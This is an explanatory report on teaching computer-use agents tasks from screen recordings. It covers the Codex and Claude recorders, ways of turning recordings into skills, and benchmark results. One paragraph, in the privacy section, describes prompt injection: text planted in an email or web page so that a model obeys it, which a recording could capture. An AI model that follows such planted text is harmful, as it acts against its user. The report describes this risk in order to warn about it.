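A demonstration may seem to show that a person doesn't care about something, such as how close a robot arm passes to a laptop, when the person simply wasn't thinking about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies features whose importance the demonstrations left unclear, describes them in ordinary language, and asks the person to demonstrate the task again with them in mind. In a study with a physical robot, this matched what people wanted better than the alternatives tested. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot asks targeted questions instead of requesting new demonstrations, and it tells the person which features to consider when answering. Both changes helped, especially when the robot could ask only a few questions.

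Language models don't always ask about the right things. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models saw a person's plan and asked questions to find out the person's real goals. Mistral asked six questions on average, Qwen four and Gemma two, but fewer than a fifth of Qwen's were purely about clarifying goals. DeepSeek answered on the person's behalf from a complete list of the goals. It often repeated the whole list, which a bookkeeper who has never written down the rule can't do.

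The form of a question also affects how many questions an agent needs to ask. *Just Like This* (2026) proposes, but does not test, an agent that chooses whether to ask for a name, a number, a pointing gesture or a demonstration, depending on what is still unclear. With 2,290 possible limits left after the morning's pile, an agent that asked about one invoice at a time could need 12 answers to find the right limit. If the bookkeeper knows the limit, the agent could ask for the number and need only one answer.

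## Recording a task on the screen

The simplest way to show an agent how to handle a case is to record the screen while handling it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released features that turn such a recording into a skill file.

### The recorders in Codex and Claude

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a log of product changes, announced Record & Replay for the Codex app on 18 June. To record a task, the user chooses "Record a skill" from a menu, adds context to a suggested prompt, and sends it. After giving Codex permission to record, the user does the task and stops the recording from the menu bar or by telling Codex. Codex then drafts a skill that explains when to use it, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow, and how to check the result.

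To use the skill later, the bookkeeper starts a new conversation and supplies the new folder of invoices. Codex can do the same job through a browser or a connected service, if one is available, instead of repeating the recorded clicks as a macro recorder would.

Anthropic followed in July with Record a skill in Cowork, the part of the Claude app for longer tasks. While the user works, a bar on the screen counts the steps captured. The user clicks "Done" to finish or "Discard" to throw the recording away. Recording stops automatically after about ten minutes, and Claude then receives the steps captured, even if the task is unfinished. Ten minutes is enough for about 20 invoices at thirty seconds each, or fewer if the bookkeeper explains each one.

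Claude shows the proposed skill to the user, who can read it before saving it. If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. The bookkeeper should read such a proposal closely, because a recording made on a morning with no new suppliers could lead Claude to weaken the rule about them.

| | Record & Replay | Record a skill |
|---|---|---|
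| Where it runs | Codex app on a Mac | Claude app on a Mac |
| Who can use it | Not available at launch in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland | Pro, Max and Team plans, but not Free or Enterprise |
| What it captures | Actions and window content | Video of the screen, clicks, typing and voice |
| Time limit | None stated | About 10 minutes |
| What it produces | A draft skill | A new skill or changes to an existing one |
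| What the company keeps | Not stated | Screenshots, but no video or audio |

Record & Replay also needs Computer Use, the feature that lets Codex operate other applications. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task* reports that Computer Use had reached the EU on 16 June, but Record & Replay was not available there.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no change to the recorder up to 12 November, but since September Anthropic has gradually been making all of Cowork's functions available in ordinary conversations on the Pro and Max plans, so users may no longer need to open Cowork first. Neither company's guide reports how often the resulting skills work.

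### What each channel captures

A recorder can draw on up to four sources of information. Two are the video of the screen and the log of mouse and keyboard events. Another is the *accessibility tree*, the structured list of on-screen controls, with names and roles, that an operating system keeps for assistive software such as screen readers. The last is narration, which is whatever the user says while working. Here is what each could contribute when the bookkeeper forwards Ostrow's $240 invoice:

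| Channel | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The invoice, the amount and the pages the bookkeeper opened | Key presses that change nothing on the screen |
| Mouse and keyboard events | A click at a certain point, and the exact text typed | What was under the pointer |
| Accessibility tree | That the click landed on a button named "Forward" | Controls that the application doesn't label |
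| Narration | "We've never paid them before" | Anything the bookkeeper doesn't think to mention |

The channels work best together. For example, if the bookkeeper copies an invoice number with a keyboard shortcut, the screen may not change. The event log contains the shortcut, and the video shows which number the bookkeeper had selected.

The accessibility tree names the controls directly, so it could make the video unnecessary if it were complete and reliable. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, found such descriptions "often incomplete, inconsistent, or unavailable", and built a system that uses only the screen image. Products differ in whether they use the tree. Claude's recorder asks for the Mac's Accessibility permission, but Anthropic says this is for tracking the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI says that Codex observes window content, but doesn't specify whether that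 means images, text or both.

Only narration is likely to include the reason for a decision. OpenAI's manual doesn't mention recording speech, so a Codex user would need to type the reasons into the opening prompt or add them to the finished skill.

### How to make a useful recording

OpenAI advises people to record tasks that they already know how to complete and that have stable steps and a clear test of success. A recording made without a plan can stall halfway, as one did in the SmallStar trials.

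The bookkeeper should state the goal and which inputs vary before starting. For the invoice job, the bookkeeper could say, "I'm sorting new supplier invoices. The folder changes every day, but the manager's address stays the same." Otherwise the agent has to guess from a single recording which values change.

The data should be realistic. If the bookkeeper types "test" into every field, the agent learns where the fields are but not what belongs in them. An invoice for $1 from a supplier called "Test" also gives the bookkeeper no reason to check the supplier list or think about the $1,000 limit, so the recording won't include those decisions.

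Skipped steps need an explanation. The bookkeeper knows Deane Stationery well and files its invoice without checking the list, then checks the list for Ostrow. An agent could conclude that the check is optional, or that only caterers need it. Saying "I'm not checking Deane because we pay them every month" prevents this. Looking up Deane anyway during the recording would be better still, so the agent sees the check it will have to do itself.

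The recording should stop when the task ends. If a bookkeeper keeps recording while tidying the inbox, the invoice skill may end with the step "archive old newsletters." *ShowUI-Aloha* describes the same difficulty with recordings of ordinary work, which have no marked boundaries between tasks.

### Private information in a recording

Claude's recorder captures everything on the screen and everything the user says for the whole session. Anthropic tells users to close any files, applications and conversations they don't want to include, and not to type passwords. Turning off notifications also makes sense, since a private message could appear during the recording.

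Even if the bookkeeper closes other windows, the recording may still show suppliers' bank details from the invoices themselves. The bookkeeper can avoid this by recording with invented invoices that have plausible names and amounts, preferably in a test copy of the accounts.

Anthropic doesn't retain the video or audio, but a set of screenshots stays in the Cowork task until the user deletes the task. The skill can also contain private information. If Claude copied an account number into an example, everyone the bookkeeper shared the skill with would receive it.

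Background recording raises larger concerns because the user doesn't choose a task to show. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) describes a feature, released in August, that logs clicks, typing, switches between applications and information from the accessibility system. It takes no screenshots, unlike Chronicle, the preview it replaced. It is off by default, and in a company an administrator must allow it before employees can turn it on. According to 9to5Mac, ChatGPT may suggest turning repeated work into a skill, much as Eager offered to take over when it detected a pattern. But the log contains no explanations because the user wasn't trying to teach anything.

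The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, lists data breaches and prompt injection among the risks. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in an email or web page, hoping that a model will obey it. OpenAI's *Chronicle* had warned that the earlier feature increased this risk and stored its memories unencrypted. A deliberate recording could also capture planted text if a malicious email were open, which is another reason to read a proposed skill before saving it.

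### How ShowUI-Aloha turns events into steps

OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in detail how their systems interpret a recording. ShowUI-Aloha, an open-source system from the National University of Singapore released in January 2026, shows one way to do it. Its recorder saves full-screen video at 30 frames per second and a separate log of timestamped mouse and keyboard events.

The raw log is hard to use. In one example, a user clicks the search bar in Windows and types "github". The six letters alone produce up to 12 events, a press and a release for each key. Events for different keys also overlap, because the user presses U before letting go of H.

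A cleaning program therefore combines the events into actions. It turns a run of key presses into one piece of typed text, and a mouse press, movement and release into one drag. It also applies Backspace presses, so the text matches what the user finally entered, and removes the stray single click that precedes a double click.

For each action, the system then takes two images from the video, one of the whole screen and one close-up. It draws a translucent red X where the user clicked, or a red line along the path of a drag. A vision model can identify what was under the pointer from these images, which solves a problem that macro recorders had with coordinates.

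Finally, the model writes a four-part caption for each action. It receives the two images, some hints about that type of action, and a summary of up to three previous steps. For the click on the search bar, the caption amounts to this:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What is on the screen | A folder is open, and the red X is on the search bar |
| Think | What the user probably intends | The user wants to search from the taskbar |
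| Action | What the user did | Click the search bar |
| Expectation | What should happen next | A search box opens for typing |

The action refers to the search bar by name, so the agent can look for it even if it has moved. After it clicks, the agent can check the result against the expectation.

The "think" part is less reliable because it is the model's guess, not the user's explanation. When the bookkeeper forwards Ostrow's invoice, the model might write that the user wants the manager to approve it. This is true, but it doesn't explain why Ostrow's invoice needs approval and Deane's doesn't. If the bookkeeper handled Deane's invoice more than three steps earlier, the summary wouldn't include it, so the model couldn't compare the two.

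### What the demonstrations added

The developers tested ShowUI-Aloha on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of computer tasks in real applications. For each task, a tester first demonstrated a variant with different details. For example, the tester might copy one file called "pikachu" to another folder, and the agent would then have to copy all files whose names end in "failed.ipynb" while keeping their folder structure. The agent had one attempt at each task, with a limit of 50 steps. It scored one point for completing the task and zero otherwise.

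ShowUI-Aloha completed 217 of the 361 tasks, or 60.1 per cent. It did best in the Chrome browser, with 42 of 46, and worst on tasks that involved several applications, with 35 of 93. These multi-application tasks are closer to the bookkeeper's job, which requires both email and accounting software.

The best agent without demonstrations in the developers' comparison scored 56.4 per cent, but they warn that the figures aren't directly comparable. The other agents ran under the official OSWorld procedure, which gives partial credit. A smaller test is more informative because the developers ran the same system with and without demonstrations. It completed 19 of the 30 tasks with them and 11 without.

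One example suggests why demonstrations help. An agent had to edit a file and save the change in a Git repository, a folder where software tracks the history of changes. Without a demonstration, the agent edited a copy in a different folder, then opened the Git program and repeatedly tried to save changes, though the repository contained none. ShowUI-Aloha had seen a person copy the edited file into the repository before saving the change, and did the same.

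Newer agents can already carry out more of these procedures unaided. ShowUI-Aloha used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Video-as-Experience* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a 61.7 per cent success rate on OSWorld for Gemini-3.5-flash with no demonstration. The OSWorld tests also state the goal in words, so they measure whether an agent can learn a procedure from a recording, but not whether it can learn an unstated rule about which invoices the manager should see.

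### Learning from other people's videos

An agent can also learn from demonstrations that its user didn't make, such as tutorial videos on YouTube. These have no event log, so software has to infer the clicks and typing from the footage. Song and colleagues trained a model on about 600,000 recorded examples from web pages to identify the action taken between two consecutive screenshots. They then applied it to 53,125 tutorial videos.

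The model identified the action correctly, including the position of a click or the text typed, 91.7 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get every step of a ten-step tutorial right only about 42 per cent of the time. It also recognises only six types of action, and keyboard shortcuts are not among them. A recorder on the user's computer avoids both problems by logging the events directly.

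In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent search for video tutorials when it received a task. They found relevant videos for 211 of 361 OSWorld tasks. Their system cuts each video into short segments and describes what each one achieves. Before every action, the agent chooses the most useful segment, or none.

In both studies, and in the newer one by Sun and colleagues, tutorials raised success rates on OSWorld only slightly:

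| Study | Agent's model | Without tutorials | With tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| Song and colleagues | OpenAI o3 | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| Song and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| Liu and colleagues (211 tasks with videos) | GPT-5 mini | 46.8% | 50.3% |
| Sun and colleagues (with retries) | Gemini-3.5-flash | 67.7% | 68.7% |

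Claude 4 Sonnet completed about six more of the 361 tasks, and some of that gain could be due to chance. Training a model on the videos can have a larger effect. Song and colleagues raised one small model's success rate from 1.9 to 13.0 per cent this way, though the model had not been built for computer use.

Whether a video helped depended heavily on how the agent received it. In Song and colleagues' tests, screenshots helped all three models when accompanied by written actions and reasons, but helped none of them on their own. Liu and colleagues' agent succeeded on 45.8 per cent of tasks when given a whole video instead of a chosen segment, slightly worse than with no video. Sun and colleagues found a larger drop, from 43.5 to 38.7 per cent, when they put raw video into a small model's context. These results support the advice to keep recordings short and suggest that converting a recording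 into written steps can improve performance as well as save space.

Sun and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether narration helps. Their system writes guidance from video tutorials. With the same model, its success rate on OSWorld rose from 46.4 per cent when it watched the tutorials without sound to 50.0 per cent with sound, and on a second set of tasks it rose from 24.2 to 26.3 per cent. These gains of 3.6 and 2.1 points are smaller than the 6 and 5 points that the paper credits to sound, which come from a comparison with a different model.

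Speech alone doesn't seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues' agent did no better with transcripts alone than with no tutorial, at 46.7 per cent. Tutorial makers are also explaining things to an audience, so a bookkeeper talking through a routine job may explain much less.

A stronger agent gained more from checking its own work than from watching tutorials. Gemini-3.5-flash's score on OSWorld rose from 61.7 to 67.7 per cent when it could review its attempts and try again. Tutorials added one more point when Sun and colleagues' specially trained model wrote the guidance, and nothing when Gemini wrote its own. On the second set of tasks, tutorials added between two and three points.

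A YouTube tutorial might still help the bookkeeper's agent use an unfamiliar accounting package by showing where to enter an invoice or how to forward one. But it is unlikely to explain that this firm's manager wants to see a $240 invoice from a new caterer.

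## Turning a recording into reusable instructions

The bookkeeper's recording shows Ostrow's $240 invoice going to the manager, but only as a stream of clicks and key presses. To make the recording useful for other invoices, software has to group these events into actions, and the actions into subgoals. It also has to decide which values should change with each invoice, which steps depend on earlier ones, and how an agent can tell it has finished.

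Here is the part of the recording that covers Ostrow, after software has reduced well over a hundred events to 13 actions:

```
 1. Click the email from Ostrow Catering
 2. Click the attached invoice
 3. Click "Suppliers" in the accounting software
 4. Type "Ostrow Catering" in the search box
 5. Press Enter
 6. Click "New bill"
 7. Type "Ostrow Catering" in the supplier field
 8. Type "240.00" in the amount field
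 9. Click "Save"
10. Click the email from Ostrow Catering
11. Click "Forward"
12. Type the manager's address
13. Click "Send"
```

### From events to actions

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people doing work such as analysing data and designing a logo. The recordings averaged 5,831 events each. The researchers combined these events much as ShowUI-Aloha does, treating any two clicks within a tenth of a second as a double click, which reduced the average to 981 actions.

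The thresholds are a matter of judgement. *AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records and replays tasks on a Mac. It allows 0.35 seconds between the two clicks of a double click, and adds a "wait" step whenever the user pauses for more than 0.8 seconds, so a user who stopped to think about Ostrow would record an instruction to wait. For typed text, the system tries to read the field's final text instead of the keystrokes. This matters in Chinese, for example, where people type Latin letters and then pick characters from a menu.

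A recording also needs to identify the target of each action. WorkRecorder, the recording tool in *Work2Skill*, looks up each click in the accessibility tree and can produce descriptions such as "Left Click push button - Calendar". Because a click on a button also falls inside the surrounding toolbar and window, WorkRecorder favours small controls that a user can operate.

### From actions to subgoals

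A *subgoal* is a named group of consecutive steps that achieves one part of the task. In the Ostrow recording, actions 3 to 5 look up the supplier and actions 6 to 9 enter the invoice.

Fixed rules can find many of these groups. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) starts a new subgoal when the user moves to another page or part of the screen, or switches from navigating to entering data. It keeps key presses together if they form one operation, such as opening a tool by searching for it in a menu.

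Wang and colleagues compare successive screenshots and start a new group of actions when many pixels change, as when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. This alone produces too many groups, because zooming in on a page also changes many pixels. A language model therefore merges neighbouring groups that serve the same purpose. For example, it combines adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders into one step for formatting a spreadsheet.

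*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model throughout. The model first goes backwards through the events to find where each action ended, because only later events confirm that a change was complete. It then goes forwards through the actions to find where the user started on each new goal.

Their method can also separate unrelated tasks, which matters if the bookkeeper answers a colleague's question in the middle of the invoices. It keeps a summary of each task and a list of the files and names that belong to it, and uses these to assign each new activity to a task. To test this, the researchers cut up recordings of 2 to 15 tasks and shuffled the pieces. The method's grouping scored 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

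### Deciding which values should change

AppAgent-Claw makes a cautious first guess at which values should vary. It proposes typed text as a parameter if the text looks like the final content of a message, for instance because the user sent it right after typing it. It normally keeps search terms fixed, since a different search could bring up a different screen and cause the next click to miss. A person or an agent then reviews the proposals.

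That caution suits AppAgent-Claw because it replays recordings without a language model and finds each button by comparing the screen with a saved image. The same caution would make the invoice job fail, because the agent has to search the supplier list for a different name each time.

*Work2Skill* has a language model write the instructions, following a guide to what it should keep. The model replaces names, dates, filenames and similar details with descriptions of what the new task will supply, but keeps formulas, thresholds, quantities and rules for choosing between items. Under this guide, $240 would become "the invoice amount", and the $1,000 limit would stay if the bookkeeper had mentioned it.

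The model sometimes leaves details specific to the recording in the reusable instructions. One of the recordings shows someone booking a restaurant and looking for alternatives near Scranton, Pennsylvania. The resulting skill takes the restaurant, date and number of guests from each new request, but several of its steps still have the agent look for restaurants in the Scranton area. Someone planning a dinner in another town would have to notice and change those steps.

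### Order, repetition and conditions

Some accounting software adds a supplier to its list as soon as someone saves the first invoice, so the instructions must have the agent look up the supplier before entering the invoice. Otherwise, even new suppliers will already be on the list when the agent checks.

The order of steps also mattered in the restaurant task. The user wanted a table for ten at Cotogna, and asked the agent to look at three alternatives and save two as favourites before confirming the booking. The skill from Work2Skill included instructions to confirm the booking last and to check whether the search page had reset the date or the number of guests. With this skill, GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements. With guidance that two other methods had produced from the same recording, it made the booking but didn't finish the work on the alternatives, and met only four.

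Jiang and colleagues treat activity as repetition when the same pattern appears at least twice with little changing except the item involved. The bookkeeper's four invoices would qualify, so the steps for entering one could become a loop over all the invoices in the folder. The method uses a second kind of loop when someone repeats an activity until a condition holds, such as changing a website until it passes a test.

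Like Eager and ALLOY, their method leaves out conditions, because a recording shows only the path the person took. The condition that distinguishes Ostrow's invoice from Deane's still has to come from narration, a written instruction or the answer to a question.

Real recordings also contain mistakes and detours. In the 38 work sessions that Jiang and colleagues studied, people corrected errors in 89 per cent and searched for something in 87 per cent. A language model acting as judge rated about 80 per cent of the method's step descriptions as accurate where the work went smoothly, but 67 per cent where the user was mostly correcting errors. Under Work2Skill's guide, the model should drop wrong clicks and repeated attempts unless they show how to recover from a problem.

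### Adding checks, and the finished instructions

Like ShowUI-Aloha, other systems take checks from the recording. AppAgent-Claw can check that the next step's target has appeared before continuing. *Syll* (2026), an open-source automation system, stores what to wait for and what the screen should show afterwards. Work2Skill's guide also includes an instruction to check the final result. If a change needs to last, the agent may have to reload the page to check that the application saved it.

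With these additions, the 13 actions could become:

```
Inputs: an email with an invoice, showing a {supplier} and an {amount}
Fixed: the manager's address

1. Open the invoice (actions 1-2)
   Read {supplier} and {amount}.
2. Look up the supplier (actions 3-5)
   Search the supplier list for {supplier}.
   Do this before entering the invoice.
3. Enter the invoice (actions 6-9)
   Create a bill for {supplier} and {amount}, and save it.
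   Check: the bill is in the list of unpaid bills.
4. Forward the invoice (actions 10-13)
   Forward the email to the manager.
   Check: the email is in the Sent folder.
```

These instructions would work for any supplier, but they would send every invoice to the manager. The bookkeeper still has to add the $1,000 limit and the rule about new suppliers to the fourth step.

For tasks without such decisions, a careful recording can be enough. AppAgent-Claw replayed five short tasks, such as creating a note or playing a playlist, ten times each, and all 50 runs succeeded. It also succeeded in 36 more runs, some after changes such as switching the Mac to dark mode. All the runs were on one Mac, and none required the system to choose between two courses of action.

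### Does grouping the steps help?

Xing and colleagues tested whether an agent does better with subgoals than with a plain list of actions. They used 85 tasks in Google Slides and one model, Claude Sonnet 4. For each task, the agent received a description and either no demonstration or the same recorded actions in one of four formats. It attempted each task three times under each of these five conditions, for a total of 1,275 attempts, and passed a task if at least two of the three attempts succeeded.

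For 43 of the tasks, the description was vague, such as "make this slide look more professional":

| What the agent received | Vague tasks passed | Change from no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 33 of 43 (76.7%) | |
| Flat list of actions | 37 (86.0%) | 6 gained, 2 lost (p = 0.289) |
| Flat list with a type label on each action | 37 (86.0%) | 6 gained, 2 lost (p = 0.289) |
| Actions grouped into named subgoals | 39 (90.7%) | 6 gained, none lost (p = 0.031) |
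| Subgoals with parameters and expected states | 39 (90.7%) | 6 gained, none lost (p = 0.031) |

The six gains came on the same tasks in every format. In one task, the agent had to add a slide for questions at the end of a presentation, and the recording included the keyboard shortcut for a new slide. The recorded actions were enough for the agent to learn the shortcut, with or without subgoals.

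On two other tasks, grouping helped by preventing a demonstration from doing harm. The agent had completed both tasks in all three attempts without a demonstration. One was to make a title and subtitle consistent. The flat list mixed the steps for the title with those for the subtitle, and the agent confused them. When the steps were grouped into subgoals, it usually succeeded.

The evidence for that benefit is weak. The p-values in the table compare each format with no demonstration, and 0.031 would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Subgoals and the flat list gave different results on only two vague tasks. Both favored subgoals, but two differences would go the same way half the time by chance. Across all 85 tasks, subgoals without the extra annotations did better than the flat list on three and worse on one. Grouping is still a sensible default because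 it takes very little extra work.

On the 42 tasks with precise descriptions, no demonstration format helped overall. The pass rate stayed between 85.7 and 88.1 per cent with or without a demonstration. Demonstrations taught the agent to do three tasks that it couldn't do alone, but caused it to fail about as many others. On two tasks, the agent went from three successes in three attempts to none, whatever the format, because the recording contained coordinates or colours that didn't fit the task. Even the most detailed format, which marked parameters explicitly, didn't prevent these failures.

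Parameters and expected states brought no measurable benefit in this test, but the agent had little chance to use the expected states. It wrote its whole plan before software carried it out, so it never saw a screen to compare with them. An agent that watches the screen as it works might benefit more.

### An agent that goes back to the recording

Xing and colleagues converted their recordings with fixed rules. In *Work2Skill*, the agent that writes the skill decides which parts of the recording to look at. It reads the task and the list of actions, opens some of the images and starts a draft. If it is unsure about something while writing, such as what a click changed, it can look at a later moment in the video. For the restaurant booking, it examined 22 images, sampled the 156-second video twice, wrote a draft and revised it. The agent doesn't test the skill, so some mistakes may surface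 only when another agent uses it.

The researchers collected 350 successful demonstrations, about eight and a half hours in total, and released them as WorkDemo-350. Of these, 286 cover tasks from OSWorld and 64 cover tasks from MyPCBench, a collection of office and everyday jobs that depend on a particular user's circumstances. Four models wrote skills from the demonstrations and then attempted the tasks with them. The researchers also changed details of the 64 MyPCBench tasks and tested the same skills again. In one flight booking, for example, they changed the destination, the day and the side of the plane for the seat.

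This table gives the share of MyPCBench tasks on which each model met every requirement:

| Model | Original tasks, no skill | Original tasks, with skill | Changed tasks, no skill | Changed tasks, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

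The changed tasks are the fairer test, because a skill for an original task comes from a recording of someone doing exactly that task. All four models still did better with the skills. GPT-5.5's gain shrank from 16 tasks to 6, partly because it did better on the changed tasks without skills. The other three gained about as much as before. So the bookkeeper could expect a skill from one morning's recording to help somewhat with another day's invoices, though even the best model fully completed little more than half the tasks.

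The gains on OSWorld were smaller, ranging from 1.4 points for Opus 4.8 to 7.7 for GPT-5.5. OSWorld tasks depend less on one user's circumstances, and Opus 4.8 already completed 78 per cent of them without help.

Skills also worked when one model wrote them and another used them. GPT-5.5 fully completed 23.4 per cent of the original MyPCBench tasks without skills and 39.1 per cent with skills written by Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model. But its average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose by only about one point.

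Guidance from a recording can also make a capable model worse. When Opus 4.8 received a list of actions that ShowUI-Aloha had extracted from the same demonstrations, it fully completed 34.4 per cent of the original tasks, down from 42.2 per cent with no guidance. The difference is five tasks, and some of it could be chance. The researchers passed on only the "action" part of ShowUI-Aloha's captions, leaving out the observations, intentions and expectations, so the result is a fairer test of flat lists than of ShowUI-Aloha. It fits with what Xing and colleagues found on their two slide tasks.

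### Which evidence the writer needs

The Work2Skill researchers also had GPT-5.5 write skills for the 64 original tasks with one kind of evidence missing. With everything available, it then completed 31 tasks fully. It completed between 9 and 14 fewer when they removed any one of the following:

- images of the screen at the moment of each action;
- the names of the controls that the user clicked;
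- the log of mouse and keyboard events.

Removing the log reduced the number of full successes the most, to 17, only two more than GPT-5.5 achieved with no skill. This version of the test also removed the marks on the images that showed where the user had clicked, so the missing log may not explain the whole drop.

Removing the images lowered the average score the most, by 10.6 points, even though the agent could still take frames from the video. An image the recorder has already matched to an action seems easier to use than a video the agent has to search. Video alone also scored lower than a plain list of actions with the names of the controls, and both scored lower than all the evidence together.

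Letting the model choose what to look at made less difference. GPT-5.5 completed four fewer tasks when the researchers prescribed an order for inspecting the recording. Both versions let it go back for another look, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of doing so.

None of these tests included narration. As in the ShowUI-Aloha tests, the model had the goal in writing, along with any conditions in the request.

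Jiang and colleagues tried to help the writer in another way, by giving it an outline of goals, steps and loops instead of the recording itself. For each of 20 kinds of task, GPT-5-mini wrote a skill from one demonstration and then attempted other tasks of the same kind. It succeeded on 18.6 per cent of them with skills written from outlines, 14.3 per cent with the best alternative and 8.6 per cent with no skill. The paper correctly reports a 30 per cent relative improvement over the best alternative. But the percentages are consistent with 13 and 10 successes in 70 attempts, so the outline may have made a difference to only three tasks.

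### Short files and wrong assumptions

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from skills that people have written and checked. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate was 33.9 per cent without skills and 50.5 per cent with them. The agents typed commands rather than operating applications on a screen, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the bookkeeper's job.

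The longest instructions helped least. Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained 19 to 21.5 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7. Five tasks are too few to settle whether length matters, but a person reviewing a draft has good reason to cut instructions for anything the agent would do correctly without them.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did slightly worse with a skill. Often the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked, and gave no guidance on when to use a different method. For the invoice job, the skill could include a line such as "If you receive a credit note, stop and ask."

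Three of the agents also tried writing their own skills before starting, without a demonstration. Their pass rates were 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. In many of the runs the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skill file it was supposed to use. In others, the file presented a mistake as fact. For a task that required the mass of an object from a 3D scan, the agent had written in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres. Both attempts the researchers examined used this unit and were wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was correct. The people who wrote a skill for the same task had warned against this assumption in it.

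The agents in Work2Skill also wrote their own skills, and those skills helped. The demonstrations are one likely reason, since a recording shows what worked for a person, so the model has to assume less. But Work2Skill also put each skill directly in the agent's instructions, so the agent couldn't overlook it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests. These newer models probably need less help finding menus and buttons, and may write better skills.

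*SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence for skills comes from tests where someone had already picked the right skill and the agent had no memory of earlier work. It proposes a way to test agents that choose from a whole library. The bookkeeper's agent may also have to choose, and a skill for approving expense claims could have a description very similar to that of the one it needs.

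## Running a demonstrated task on a new case and checking the result

Tomorrow's pile will contain suppliers and amounts that the bookkeeper never demonstrated. The agent could repeat the recorded actions exactly, read the whole recording before it starts, or use the recording as guidance while it decides each action from the live screen. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the right bills and emails exist, because the agent's own report is often wrong.

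### Repeating the recorded actions

Exact replay is fast and predictable. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for tasks that run on a schedule, such as logging the weather every half hour. On the first run, a language model works out which commands to give. The system records these commands, then turns values such as the time or the result of an earlier command into parameters. Later runs repeat the commands without the model, which cut the average time for the weather task from 7.8 seconds to 0.9.

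In 100 replays, the commands and their order never varied. But this test counted matching commands, not correct results, so it doesn't support the 99 per cent success claimed in the paper's title. The system doesn't check what the commands produce, and any flaw in the first run recurs in every replay. It also can't follow conditions, so replaying the Ostrow recording would send every new invoice to the manager.

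### Reading the whole recording

A model that has the recording in its context can adapt the actions to a new case, but its screenshots take up a lot of space. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) studied long, repetitive jobs in *OS-Marathon*, such as filling in an expense report from a stack of receipts. Demonstrating a single repetition, such as entering one receipt, took about 30 steps and 9 million tokens (the small units into which a model divides text and images), far more than an agent could take in at once.

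Even a demonstration that fits the task may help with only part of it. In *JustRUA* (2026), GPT-6 controlled two robot arms after receiving a complete demonstration, either as 16 images or as text. One task was to flip a tile and add it to a row, which a single arm couldn't do. Without a demonstration, the model never passed the tile to the other arm. Either form corrected the plan, but the model didn't copy the demonstrated grip for the last step, and it knocked the row over and scored zero.

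UI-Mate, a computer-use agent that Tencent released in August 2026, is designed to avoid a related problem. When given the whole demonstration, the model could lose track of its progress and follow steps from a later stage. Its developers noticed this but don't report how often it happened.

### Showing one subtask at a time

UI-Mate divides a recording into subtasks before the agent starts. Each subtask has a goal, a condition that shows when it is complete, and a list of steps. As the agent works, its context includes the goals of all the subtasks as a checklist, but the steps and completion condition of the current one only. Halfway through an invoice, the bookkeeper's agent might have this in front of it:

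```
[done]     1. Open the invoice
[current]  2. Look up the supplier
              Complete when: the supplier list shows the
              search results for this supplier
              Steps: click "Suppliers" in the accounting software;
              type the supplier's name in the search box; press Enter
[to do]    3. Enter the invoice
[to do]    4. Forward or file it
```

Splitting a long recording into subtasks greatly reduces the number of steps the agent is shown at once. In one of the developers' examples, a person took 323 actions to add a feature to a computer game. The system split them into seven subtasks, so the agent was shown 72 steps at that point in the task instead of all 323.

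The steps contain no screen coordinates, so the agent has to find "Suppliers" on the live screen. If a pop-up window covers the menu, the agent should close it, even though the recording contains no such step. When the agent judges that the screen meets the completion condition, it reports the subtask as complete, and a pointer moves to the next one. If the pointer is at subtask n of N, the rule is:

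next n = min(n + 1, N) if the agent reports subtask n complete

next n = n otherwise

The developers trained the model not to copy demonstrations blindly. In the training examples, the demonstration matched the screen, matched it only in part, or was irrelevant. The developers also omitted small actions, such as scrolling, from the demonstrations, so the model had to work these out from the screen.

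The method still depends on the agent's judgement. If the results of the previous supplier search are still on the screen, the agent might mistake them for the new ones and move on without searching. The pointer also never moves back, so if the bookkeeper demonstrates one invoice and the next pile has seven, the checklist ends after the first unless someone copies its subtasks for each of the other six.

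### What the demonstrations added

The developers ran the same model on the same tasks with and without a demonstration:

| Tasks | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 office tasks | Met every requirement | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| 33 office tasks | Average progress | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| 30 OSWorld tasks | Average score | 40.3% | 65.8% |
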